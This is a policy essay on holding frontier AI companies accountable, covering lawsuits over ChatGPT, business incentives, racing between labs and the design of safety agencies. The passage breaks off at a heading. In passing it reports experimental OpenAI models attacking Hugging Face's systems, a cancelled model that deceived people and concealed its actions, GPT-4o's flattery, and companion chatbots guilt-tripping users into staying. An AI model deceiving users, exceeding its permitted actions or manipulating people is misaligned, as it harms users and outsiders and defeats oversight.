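# Holding AI companies accountable to citizens: the case for new safety agencies and how to design them

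## What does it mean for a technology company to answer to citizens?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Policy writers call them frontier developers. They largely decide for themselves how long to test a model, what to do when it misbehaves and whether to warn the police about a dangerous user. Those decisions affect many people who never bought anything from these companies.

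Advocates of new public agencies for AI safety argue that AI companies can profit from moving fast while other people bear the harm, and that no existing body has both the expertise and the legal power to make the companies explain themselves and change what they do. Critics answer that courts and existing laws can do much of this work, and that a new agency could slow useful products, fall under the industry's influence or give governments dangerous control over the technology. Both sides appeal to accountability, but the term is used loosely and needs a definition before anyone can test their arguments.

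### Bovens's definition

Much recent writing on the accountability of algorithms starts from a definition in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or an institution, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

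Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly. Under his definition, publishing a safety report makes a company transparent but not accountable, because no particular body has to read the report and question it. He also excludes consultation, in which people give their views beforehand and nobody has to justify anything afterwards. The actor must also feel obliged to come forward. That obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, but an actor free to give whatever account it likes, or none, is not accountable in his sense.

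Scholars disagree about the last element. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since without it the actor is only volunteering information. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because they can take many forms. A court may impose a fine, a minister may have to resign, or bad publicity may damage an official's reputation. A forum with a veto can block the decision itself. Another body may also impose the consequence after reading the forum's findings.

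Bovens had officials and public bodies in mind. Companies differ because citizens do not appoint their managers and cannot vote them out. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on algorithmic accountability, adds the public as a third party, alongside the developers of a system and the regulators who act as the forum. Courts often arbitrate disputes over harm. The addition matters because citizens are seldom the forum themselves and usually need a court, a parliament or an agency to question companies for them.

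### One case, step by step

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described the suit as the first of its kind against the company. The parents allege that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about his mental health. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of their account, ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources but often did not, although OpenAI's own systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content.

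The actor here is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, because a program cannot pay damages or lose its job. The parents had an obvious claim to an explanation. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that blameworthy harm almost always gives the injured person a right to demand one. But until the parents sued, they could not compel OpenAI to answer.

The suit obliged OpenAI to respond in court. The company denied that ChatGPT was to blame, and the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, complained that it had faulted Adam for breaking its terms of use, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also objected that the parents had quoted selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This means the judge can read the whole exchange but the public cannot. There is a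 good reason for the secrecy, since such cases involve private information, as OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) points out.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to describe how they test chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. It issued the orders under a power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). The companies have to answer, but the study itself ends without a ruling on any of them.

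The court has to decide the Raines' claims, and it has been slow. California's courts coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). More than fifteen months after the Raines filed, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) described families who still did not know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

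Some consequences came sooner. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT, and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the suit or its publicity played a part. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) adds a separate last step to Bovens's scheme, in which judgment and sanction should lead to an update of the system, so that accountability bears on the future as well as the past. In this case, OpenAI made the update without a judgment and chose the terms itself.

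### Four routes from citizen to company

The easiest way for citizens to put pressure on a company is to stop buying from it. The company loses revenue, but the departing customer gets no explanation, and the threat works only if customers can tell a safer product from a riskier one. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states, their chief legal officers, accused OpenAI of misleading people with unfounded claims that harmful products were safe, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Changing supplier will also not help much if rivals have the same fault. When California sued OpenAI in November over experimental models that had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, an OpenAI spokesman replied that all the major AI laboratories face the same problem, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* on the Lithuanian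 news site tv3.lt.

A lawsuit can do more, because a court can compel documents, reach a judgment and order payment. But a suit normally has to wait for an injury, and it needs a lawyer, patience and a law that covers the case. Whether the law covers injuries involving chatbots is in doubt. Product liability law makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, but OpenAI argued in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Companies also invoke the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech. One judge rejected that defence in a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI and let most of a family's claims proceed, Bloomberg Government noted.

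Citizens can also elect lawmakers who will write stricter rules. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford University, defends this route in the Capitalisn't podcast episode *Can Democracy Coexist With Big Tech?* She concedes that nothing guarantees good regulation, but argues that citizens know how to reverse a bad public rule democratically and have no such procedure for a bad company decision. However, an election settles many questions at once, and a legislature needs a majority to act. Schaake herself said that Congress could not form one on technology during the Biden years.

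The remaining option is a regulator, a public agency with legal power to make rules, inspect companies, and impose penalties or prohibitions. It can employ experts, demand records that no individual could get, and act before anyone comes to harm. But citizens cannot order it to act, and it may lack money or a clear mandate, or come to share the industry's views. Luigi Zingales, the economist who co-hosts Capitalisn't, argued to Schaake that officials who control technology companies also gain power over data and speech, and that even in a perfect democracy the majority can overrule a minority. He prefers liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, because he thinks it protects individual rights better. Schaake replied that somebody still has to write the rules that determine when a company is liable.

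State attorneys general use more than one of these routes. Voters in most US states elect them, and they can sue on the public's behalf without waiting for a new statute. The eight who sued in October did not wait for federal AI rules (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). But a judge has to agree with them before the company must change anything.

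### People who are not customers

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. It considered telling the police but decided that the account posed no credible risk of serious physical harm, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*. Families of victims allege that several employees recommended calling the Canadian police and that the company decided against it to protect its reputation. No court has ruled on those allegations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

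Some of the victims may have used ChatGPT, but they could not have protected themselves by buying or cancelling anything. They did not know about the conversations, and even their government could not see them afterwards. British Columbia asked OpenAI for the chat records and OpenAI refused, the province's attorney general said in September when she announced a lawsuit (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Like the bereaved families, the province was now suing in a foreign court.

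The families sued abroad because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about 470,000 Canadian dollars and in most cases gives nothing to the relatives of a wrongfully killed child, according to their lawyers in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). OpenAI has asked the California court to send the cases back to British Columbia, and a hearing on that request is due on 17 December. In November it also asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that ChatGPT is an online service and not a product, and that the company is not a licensed psychotherapist and so had no duty to protect third parties, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). OpenAI also wants the account's full history to stay sealed.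 The province objects that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and proposes to black out only the sensitive parts.

Unlike a customer, who can point to what the company sold her and what it told her about it, an outsider must often begin by persuading a judge that the company owed her any duty of care at all. The two claims can raise different questions even when both people are dead. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that a federal judge let a suit for his estate continue alongside a state suit for hers, partly because whether the chatbot's design caused her death is a separate question from whether it caused his.

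The other routes are no easier for outsiders. They have no subscription to cancel, and they may never learn that an AI system played a part in what happened to them. If they live in another country, they cannot vote where the company is based. People who face a risk but have not yet been injured usually cannot sue, so they depend almost entirely on what public authorities do.

### Institutes and regulators

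Public authorities differ greatly in what they can make a company do. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests and studies advanced AI but usually cannot give companies orders. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told CityNews that the country's AI Safety Institute was "working with OpenAI" to assess its safety protocols. A body without legal powers depends on this kind of cooperation. It can ask questions and form an expert opinion, but the company can decline to answer, and an unfavourable opinion carries no penalty of its own.

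Bovens described ombudsmen and audit offices as being in a similar position. They expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Parliament does that by putting pressure on the minister. An institute can likewise contribute to accountability if a body with power acts on its findings. A regulator has that power itself, but it may know less about AI models than an institute does, and a legal right to ask questions is of little use to an inspector who cannot understand the answers.

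### Before release and after harm

Public rules also differ in when they apply. Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged it safe enough. The regulator's power to refuse approval is the veto that Bovens lists among the possible consequences. Damages and fines come after somebody has suffered harm or broken a rule. But the two approaches overlap, because the prospect of paying for harm gives a company a reason to prevent it.

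Penalties work only if someone can trace the harm to the company and prove the cause, and if the company has enough money to pay. Even then, they cannot undo a death. Approval before release avoids these problems, but it requires officials to judge a product that the public has not yet used, and if they are too cautious, people lose benefits that nobody counts. A founding member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, argues in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that oversight which responds only to individual cases after harm is too slow for AI. The essay proposes a set of bodies independent of both companies and governments, so people who agree that oversight should come earlier may still disagree about who should do it.

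An AI model can do harm before it is released, so even a check at release can come too late. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental versions, and California's complaint concerns how OpenAI built and tested them. A rule that applied only once a product went on sale would not have covered them.

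## How do AI companies make money, and how does that affect safety?

How long a company tests a model before release depends partly on what another month of testing would cost. That cost depends on how the company earns, raises and spends money. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on investors and on selling access to their models. Google and Meta can also pay for AI with revenue from their older businesses, mainly advertising.

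AI companies often quote annualised revenue, which projects recent sales, often those of a single month, over a full year. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says Anthropic had reported $65 billion at the end of July. The two companies count revenue differently. An earlier figure of $68 billion for OpenAI included gross revenue from partnerships to make comparison with Anthropic easier, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026).

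### Sales to businesses

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use its models. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. It reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, up from $1.16 billion a year before. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers who had spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900.

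Charging by use gives AI companies a reason to build models that can work for hours without supervision, since long tasks use more computing than short questions. It also gives them a reason to make those models reliable. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and each could switch to another company if a model damaged its systems or lied about what it had done.

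There is good evidence that companies respond to this. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. In internal tests the model had deceived people more often than its predecessor and had not always disclosed what it had done, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026). It also sometimes continued a task without checking with the user, and used outside tools when that could be risky. But it wrote better and gave up less easily. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between respecting limits and persisting when a task gets hard. OpenAI gave up this improvement while trying to catch up with Anthropic.

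However, paying customers would suffer from these faults and complain about them. A business has much less reason to pay for the safety of people who aren't its customers. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July were undergoing an internal test, so no customer was involved.

Customers may also find it hard to leave. In a poll of 500 US executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their enterprise would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Such a customer can still complain, but its threat to switch is weak.

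### Subscriptions and flattery

OpenAI has more consumers to please. Its products reach more than a billion people a week, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026), and some of them pay a monthly fee. A flat fee rewards OpenAI for making a product that people like enough to renew. It does not by itself reward the heaviest possible use, because every answer uses computing power. But OpenAI also limits how much subscribers can use and sells them extra credits. In November it corrected a billing error that had undercharged for its new GPT-6.2 models, which meant subscribers would reach their limits on the larger model 40% faster. Gupta, in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, notes that this could lead heavy users to buy more credits.

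A product that people like is not always good for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and later said this was the wrong decision.

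OpenAI measured approval because it is easy to measure and commercially valuable, and training on it made the model flattering. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone at the company wanted a flattering model in order to sell subscriptions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues also found that users prefer flattery. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became less willing to repair it, yet they rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

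Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, provide more direct evidence. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In about two-fifths of them, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. When such replies were tested on about 3,300 American adults, the most effective ones produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as a neutral goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

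But the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. A company that measures only conversation length will see the gain immediately and the loss much later. It was unclear from the audit whether the companies had designed these replies or trained their chatbots on data that produced them. Either way, the replies were avoidable, since one of the six apps, Flourish, did not use them.

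### Advertising

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT on some American users to help pay for its computing, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. By November the advertisements were bringing in an annualised $2 billion. Gupta reported that the annualised rate reached $3 billion on Cyber Monday, the online sales event after Thanksgiving, though Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, warned against making too much of one day. So advertising supplies perhaps 4% to 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

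When a user pays a flat subscription, an extra hour of chat costs the company money, but if the user sees advertisements, that hour may earn it some. A company that sells advertising also gains from knowing what people want to buy, and may be tempted to favour advertisers in its recommendations. These fears are reasonable but rest mostly on experience with social media. The GPT-4o episode cannot support them, because it happened nine months before OpenAI announced its advertising test.

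The fears will matter more if advertising grows, and OpenAI plans to show ads to more users. When its revenue growth reportedly stagnated, the company answered Fortune's questions by talking about its advertising and cybersecurity businesses, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

### Government contracts

Governments buy AI too, and they can penalise a supplier in ways that no other customer can. In March 2026 the US defence department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it usually reserves for foreign entities. Anthropic had insisted on safeguards against its models being used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and it sued over the designation, according to Ramos's *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI*. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to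 supply the department with AI for classified work. OpenAI said the agreement kept strict ethical and safety limits, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*.

In this case the buyer punished a safeguard, but a different government could use its purchasing to encourage safeguards. Ramos, a former UNESCO official, points out that public purchasing makes up about 13% of the economy in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that contracts could require safety tests before a high-risk system goes into use.

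### Investors and suppliers

AI companies spend investors' money long before they earn it back from customers. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. It then raised another $81 billion in the largest IPO in history. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September, and its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, Hindustan Times reported. Investors who buy at such prices need revenue to keep growing fast. OpenAI's investors have become more worried about its finances since growth stalled, and the company has reduced its latest funding round.

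Much of the money goes to cloud companies and chip makers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion on computing through the end of the decade. Anthropic's agreements could total $807 billion over the coming decade, although some are conditional and the final bill may be lower, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic expects to pay one supplier, SpaceX's AI business, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter, when thezvi puts its total revenue at $16.8 billion.

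AI companies have to book computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use. Where the payments are fixed, a company that postpones a model loses sales and saves very little. Suppliers also have reason to want AI companies to grow, since Oracle and Nvidia rely on OpenAI as a major customer. Some suppliers also sell AI companies' models to their own customers. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through cloud providers, according to ITPro, and one of them, Google, sells a competing model.

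It is harder to show that this pressure has ever caused an unsafe release, and there are examples of companies citing safety or security as a reason to delay. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, even while it struggled to meet demand. Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's IPO in September, saying that safety problems made it an "ill-advised moment" to go public. Investors may also want caution for commercial reasons. The analyst Carolina Milanesi said in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that when a company sells itself on safety, "safety credibility is the thing public investors are being asked to pay for".

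Anthropic has also given its managers some legal room to put safety ahead of profit. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the directors, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements make it harder for impatient shareholders to force a release, but they do not oblige the managers to delay one. thezvi also notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

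### The race between rivals

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that commercial incentives could make such risks worse by causing "a race to the bottom".

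Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Within nine hours, the heads of rival laboratories had endorsed the idea, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

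A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and the public gains little if those rivals build the same systems anyway. This helps explain why people who control the speed of their own companies ask for help in slowing down. Each company can sincerely prefer that all slow down and still go as fast as it can while the others do. Anthropic's conduct fits this description. It immediately committed itself to the evaluators, but thezvi concludes from the prospectus that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. In its 2025 safety policy, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

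President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation on 14 September. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* reports that he told a technology conference the same day that some care was needed, but that this did not mean stopping an industry. He added that whoever wins in AI wins. Trump also has a financial interest in the industry. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his disclosures for 2026 list millions of dollars in purchases of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies.

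Other critics suspected the companies of wanting regulation because it would help them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls for regulation were just a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry and not the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly argues that large companies can afford audits and paperwork that would ruin a new competitor.

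Trump and these critics cannot both be right about the same rule. A costly audit may well protect Anthropic from smaller rivals, while a strict limit on the speed of development would hurt the companies that are ahead. Whether the calls served the companies' interests depends on which rule they would actually accept. Sacks and Amodei also both worry about China, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

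On 29 September Amodei, Musk and four other technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits that nobody can enforce in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in mid-November, about seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. It may have fixed the faults in that time, so the timing does not show that it cut corners. But the September statements have not produced an agreed limit on speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's diagnosis of the race but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially with the winning company in charge.

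Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies take an interest in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is his account of his own company, but the recruiting mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety.

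### A worked example

Suppose a company can release a model early or test it for longer. Suppose also that early release earns an extra $200 million but adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of harm. If the accident happens, the company can lose only $10 billion, because that is all it has.

| | For the company | For society, leaving customers' benefits aside |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from early release | $200 million | $200 million |
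| Expected cost of an accident | 1% of $10 billion = $100 million | 1% of $50 billion = $500 million |
| Net result | gain of $100 million | loss of $300 million |

The company gains from releasing the model and society loses. The difference of $400 million is an external cost, which falls on people other than the company and its customers. Careful, honest managers who estimated the risk perfectly could still release too early, because the company would gain whenever the chance of an accident was below 2%, while society would lose whenever it was above 0.4%.

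A person or company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay all the damages a court awards. Normally the threat of damages makes a company weigh harm to others as if it were its own loss. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that this threat weakens once the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Such a company takes too little care, does too much of the risky activity and has less reason to insure itself.

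The company in the example would also have no financial reason to take some precautions. A safeguard that reduced the damage from $50 billion to $20 billion would save society $300 million on average, but the company would save nothing because it would lose $10 billion either way.

OpenAI and Anthropic are much richer than this imaginary company, and could pay for most accidents. But in September Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a group of rogue agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That could be more than either company has in cash. A court could also make the company pay out of the value of its business, but much of that value would probably disappear in such a disaster, and suppliers would also have claims on it.

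The example leaves several things out. If customers gained more than $300 million from having the model early, beyond what they paid for it, the release would be worthwhile overall. Managers whose careers and savings depend on the company may also fear ruin more than the calculation implies, and so be more careful. Other omissions make the problem worse. If victims had only a 50% chance of tracing the accident to the company, the accident's expected cost to the company would fall to $50 million. And if a rival was about to release a similar model, waiting could cost the company far more than $200 million in sales.

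### Where the incentives favour safety

The main objection to this reasoning is that failure already hurts AI companies badly, because they can lose customers, staff and lawsuits well before they run out of money. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 and the rapid withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o both support this objection. In both cases, users could notice the fault themselves, and the company could correct it by withdrawing a product.

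The Hugging Face attack is a harder test of whether reputation disciplines AI companies, because the victim was an outsider. OpenAI's sales growth sped up in the quarter of the attack, helped by the launch of GPT-6 in September. Growth stalled only in the next two months, which people familiar with the matter attributed largely to the weak reception of GPT-6.2. Sales might have grown even faster without the attack, and other things changed at the same time. But if customers punished OpenAI for the attack, the effect was too small to show in the totals, unlike the response to GPT-6.2. The cancelled model had been due in October, so some of the shortfall may even have come from OpenAI's caution in cancelling it.

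Lawsuits can protect outsiders better than customers do, because victims can sue without having bought anything. The suits against OpenAI give it a reason to take more care, but that reason is weaker while its defences have a fair chance of succeeding in court. In the example, a company whose defences succeed may have far less than $10 billion at stake.

Commercial incentives therefore work best against faults that paying customers notice quickly, such as a coding agent that lies about its work. They work less well when users enjoy the fault, such as flattery, or when the buyer objects to a safeguard, as the Pentagon did. They are weakest against rare, very large accidents that harm people who aren't customers. A company that spends money to prevent such accidents still has to compete with rivals that don't.

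## Should a safety agency take companies' business models into account?

Even if commercial incentives give AI companies too little reason to prevent some harms, it does not follow that a safety agency should deal with those incentives itself. The case that it should rests on four claims:

1. The harm a model does depends on how a company sells it and how people use it, as well as on what the model can do.
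2. Incentives shape both the model and the way the company sells it.
3. A public body that only tests models can neither see those incentives nor change them.
4. A safety agency's powers and its remit, meaning the subjects it may deal with, should therefore extend to business models.

Someone can accept the first two claims and still prefer a small technical agency, so each needs its own test.

### Capability and use

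In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published the editorial "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. Lazar summarises it in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* as an argument against a narrow technical approach to safety. He and Nelson called instead for a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats a technology and the people and institutions around it as a single system.

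The word "sociotechnical" comes from a study of coal mining, which Chen and Metcalf recount in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. After the Second World War, a mine owner bought machinery that should have raised output, but the miners slowed down and the gains disappeared. Researchers from Britain's Tavistock Institute found that the miners had worked in small, stable teams, took pride in them and were paid by the weight of coal they dug. The new machines needed large crews, which broke up the teams, a problem that an engineer testing only the machines would have missed.

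The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a British briefing on what AI policy can learn from other regulated industries, similarly argues that many AI risks come from how a particular system works where people use it, not from the abilities of the underlying model. The harms it lists include accidents, misuse, poor working conditions in the supply chain, and damage from products that work as intended. Gas supply, for instance, harms the climate even when nothing breaks, and Britain's energy regulator has a legal duty to help cut emissions. Testing a model on its own would reveal little about working conditions, or about effects that appear only when millions of people use it.

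Dean Ball, who later joined the Trump administration, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan reach a related conclusion from a different political position. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they note that OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when given more time to answer. What a model can do therefore depends partly on how much computing power the company lets each customer use, which is a pricing decision. They also compare banks with drug makers. A manufacturer's actions rarely make a pill more dangerous after it has left the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking, because attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and the company has to keep watching for them.

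How a model is sold and used explains less about the gravest dangers. A model's tendency to deceive people would arise during training, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, and customers could seldom detect it. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026) argues that rules aimed only at the businesses that build on a model can make products less safe. The models that attacked Hugging Face had no customers. In accidents like that one, a business model matters mainly because it affects how fast and how carefully a company builds its next system.

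### Incentives

In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US telecommunications regulator (the FCC), and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, write that the privacy violations and misinformation of the social media era "were not accidents of technology". In their view, companies chose to keep the savings and let society bear the costs, and many of the same companies now lead in AI. Schaake similarly told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting the Tech Coup*, that if AI puts people out of work, AI companies will not pay for those workers' retraining or benefits.

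Companies can also choose a business model partly to escape existing rules. A former director of the national AI office under President Biden calls this "accountability arbitrage" in the Financial Times' *How to close AI's accountability loophole* (2026). Uber said it was a technology platform, not a taxi company, and Airbnb argued that it owed no hotel taxes. OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product, is the same kind of argument, whatever its legal merits.

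However, Wheeler's account relies heavily on social media, and not all AI companies make money the way social media companies do. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he describes today's AI models as a continuation of the platforms' business of predicting what users will click and buy. That description fits Google and Meta better than Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from customers who pay based on how much they use. Wheeler's description of deliberate choices also doesn't fit GPT-4o's flattery, which was apparently an accident of training.

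The second claim is therefore true, but it can't be used to predict how an incentive will affect a company's behavior. Depending on the product and the buyer, the desire for revenue can lead a company to cancel a deceptive model or release a flattering one. An agency would have to examine each case, so it would need good information about companies more than a fixed theory of what they want.

### What testers can see and change

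The clearest example of a public body with a narrow technical remit is the UK's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech (Kyle, 2025). In his statement to Parliament, he described the work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with AI companies (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

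Testers like these see what a model does but not why the company built it that way, and often they do not need to know. A simple test for flattery would have caught the fault in GPT-4o without anyone examining OpenAI's finances. But testing a model cannot reveal how a company will make some other decisions. OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account to the police, and an outsider could not have learned how they would choose by examining ChatGPT. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly argues that even well-executed tests of models cannot prevent harm on their own, partly because the necessary expertise is often found outside AI companies.

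The claim that testers cannot change incentives is weaker, because it confuses the range of issues a body covers with the powers it has. If a model could not go on sale until it passed the institute's tests, its maker would lose revenue by skimping on safety, even if the institute never examined the company's finances. Institutes have little influence on incentives mainly because they lack such powers, and widening their remit without adding powers would only produce more advice that companies could ignore.

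### From the problem to an agency

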